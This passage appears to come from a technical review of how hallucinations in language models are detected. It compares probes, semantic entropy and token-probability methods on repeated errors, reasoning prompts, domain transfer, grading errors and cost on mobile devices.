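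Yao and colleagues use a different approach, question-answer orthogonal decomposition. They take the hidden state at the end of the question, h_Q, and at the end of the answer, h_A, and remove the part of h_A that points in the same direction as h_Q:

v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

If h_Q = (1, 0) and h_A = (3, 4), subtracting the component of h_A along h_Q leaves v = (0, 4). This is meant to remove information about the question's topic and keep information about the answer. When the training and test questions came from the same set, a probe that received both v and h_Q had the highest AUROC in all 16 combinations of model and question set, with values from 0.78 to 0.92.

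### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement-based detectors fail when a model makes the same mistake every time, as large models often did when they lacked the definition of a specialist term. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) measured how badly this affects each kind of detector. They generated each model's most probable answer and 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. They tested how well detectors separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied across samples. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA.

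| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, changing errors | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated errors | Qwen2.5 7B, changing errors | Qwen2.5 7B, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

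On repeated errors, semantic entropy's performance fell to chance or below. This is almost true by definition, since a repeated error has near-zero entropy and any variation in a correct answer makes it look more suspicious. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative. Repeated errors also had higher token probabilities and a weaker signal in the activations, though probes still detected many of them.

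Using a second model helped because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. The second model in the table has 14 billion parameters, too many for most phones. In a separate test on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter model from another family raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.85.

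As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that changed between answers became much rarer on the science questions, while repeated errors stayed about as common. Repeated errors therefore make up a smaller share of mistakes in small models than in large ones, so checking whether a model's answers agree should catch more of a small model's mistakes. However, half the wrong answers in the Second Guess experiment stayed the same when the extra option appeared. Some of these may have been guesses that matched by chance.

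Changing the prompt can reveal uncertainty that resampling misses. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about treating a pregnant woman on which Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version made the same error. Shuffling the options changed the base model's choice, but the instruction-tuned model kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

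Detection also depends on the type of question. Pythia 12B, an older open-weight model, got 28% of questions right on a medical test and 20% on a test of popular misconceptions. Changing the prompt altered its answers to 50% of the medical questions but only 20% of the misconception questions. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. A detector that works on obscure facts may therefore miss a wrong answer that repeats a popular misconception.

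### Step-by-step prompting hides the signs

Asking a model to reason step by step often makes its answers more accurate and its remaining errors harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues first showed this on multiple-choice tests. On one set of science questions, step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from its token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The reasoning made the model assign high probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones.

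One study tested every combination of three reasoning prompts, four models, four datasets, eight detectors and two ways of labelling answers. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 (57%). One dataset involved summarising news articles, so not all of this evidence is closed-book.

Reasoning prompts did the most harm to detectors that ask the model to assess itself. One model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film. With a reasoning prompt, its output also attributed the answer to reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Detectors based on agreement between samples were more robust. In the same example, 3 of 15 samples gave the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, so the disagreement was still detectable.

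Part of the fall in AUROC may occur because reasoning corrects the mistakes that were easiest to spot, which would make any detector look worse on the rest. Comparing only the questions that a model got wrong both with and without reasoning would separate this effect from any direct effect of reasoning on detection. Cheng and colleagues didn't test trained probes.

### Moving to a new domain

A probe trained on trivia may fail on medical questions. Yao and colleagues trained probes on general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. The table compares their question-removed probe with SAPLMA, an earlier probe that uses only the answer's activations.

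| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Question removed, trained on BioASQ | Question removed, trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The older probe's AUROC fell close to chance for three of the models, while the new probe's fell by at most 0.03. These results come from a single training run per model. For Qwen3 14B, a probe that read only the question reached 0.71 after the same transfer, compared with 0.77 for the full method. Much of what transfers may therefore be information about which questions are hard for the model, which can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

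The cross-layer probe transferred poorly between question sets. For Llama 7B, its AUROC fell from 0.82 on TriviaQA to 0.57 on questions about which country a city is in, even though both sets consist of simple factual questions. A threshold chosen on one set may also be wrong for another, because the scores can all shift up or down together. A hospital or law firm therefore needs some graded answers from its own field before it can rely on any detector.

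### Detectors inherit grading errors

A probe learns whatever separates answers labelled correct from those labelled wrong, so it can also learn the grader's mistakes. Suresh and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, reached 0.3. By this standard, Llama 7B got 57% of TriviaQA questions right, but Vicuna 7B, a chat model made from it, got 15%. Chat training is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. Vicuna probably wrote longer answers, which word-overlap scores penalise.

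The cross-layer probe's highest AUROC, 0.89, was also on Vicuna. That score may partly reflect the detection of long answers. Suresh and colleagues cite a human check that found the ROUGE labels 96% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the Vicuna result.

How answers are labelled right or wrong can reverse a conclusion. Reasoning prompts lowered perplexity's AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons when Cheng and colleagues labelled TriviaQA answers by matching text, but in only 3 when they compared meanings. Language model judges give better labels than string matching. When Urlana and colleagues checked 500 answers, three judges agreed with human labels on 89 to 90% of them, compared with 69% for string matching.

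Even a good judge can distort the results for a weak model. In the earlier worked example, about a third of the answers the judge accepted were false. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.84 when measured against that judge's labels. Researchers therefore need people to check a sample of the labels used to test a detector, especially for answers marked correct.

### Cost on small devices

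Token probabilities take almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them as it answers. Generating repeated answers is much slower. A phone that generates ten tokens a second needs two seconds for a 20-token answer and another 20 seconds for ten more answers, unless it can generate several at once. Semantic entropy also needs a model to compare the answers. Tan and colleagues used 16 answers, which form 120 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 240 comparisons. The three answers that sufficed in *HalluCounter* form only three pairs. Second Guess needs one more multiple-choice reply, often a single letter.

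Probes don't require the model to answer each question several times. Yao and colleagues' probe took 0.013 seconds per question, about 2% of the time Qwen3 14B took to generate an answer. Detectors that read attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens, can add more time. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026), collecting attention data added 16% to the time Qwen3 8B needed to process 2,000 tokens. The detectors in that paper check answers against a supplied text, so only the timing result is relevant to closed-book use.

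Both timings come from data-centre chips and are a poor guide to delays on a phone. A probe also needs software that gives access to the model's activations. Compression changes those activations, so developers should train and test the probe on the compressed version that people will run.
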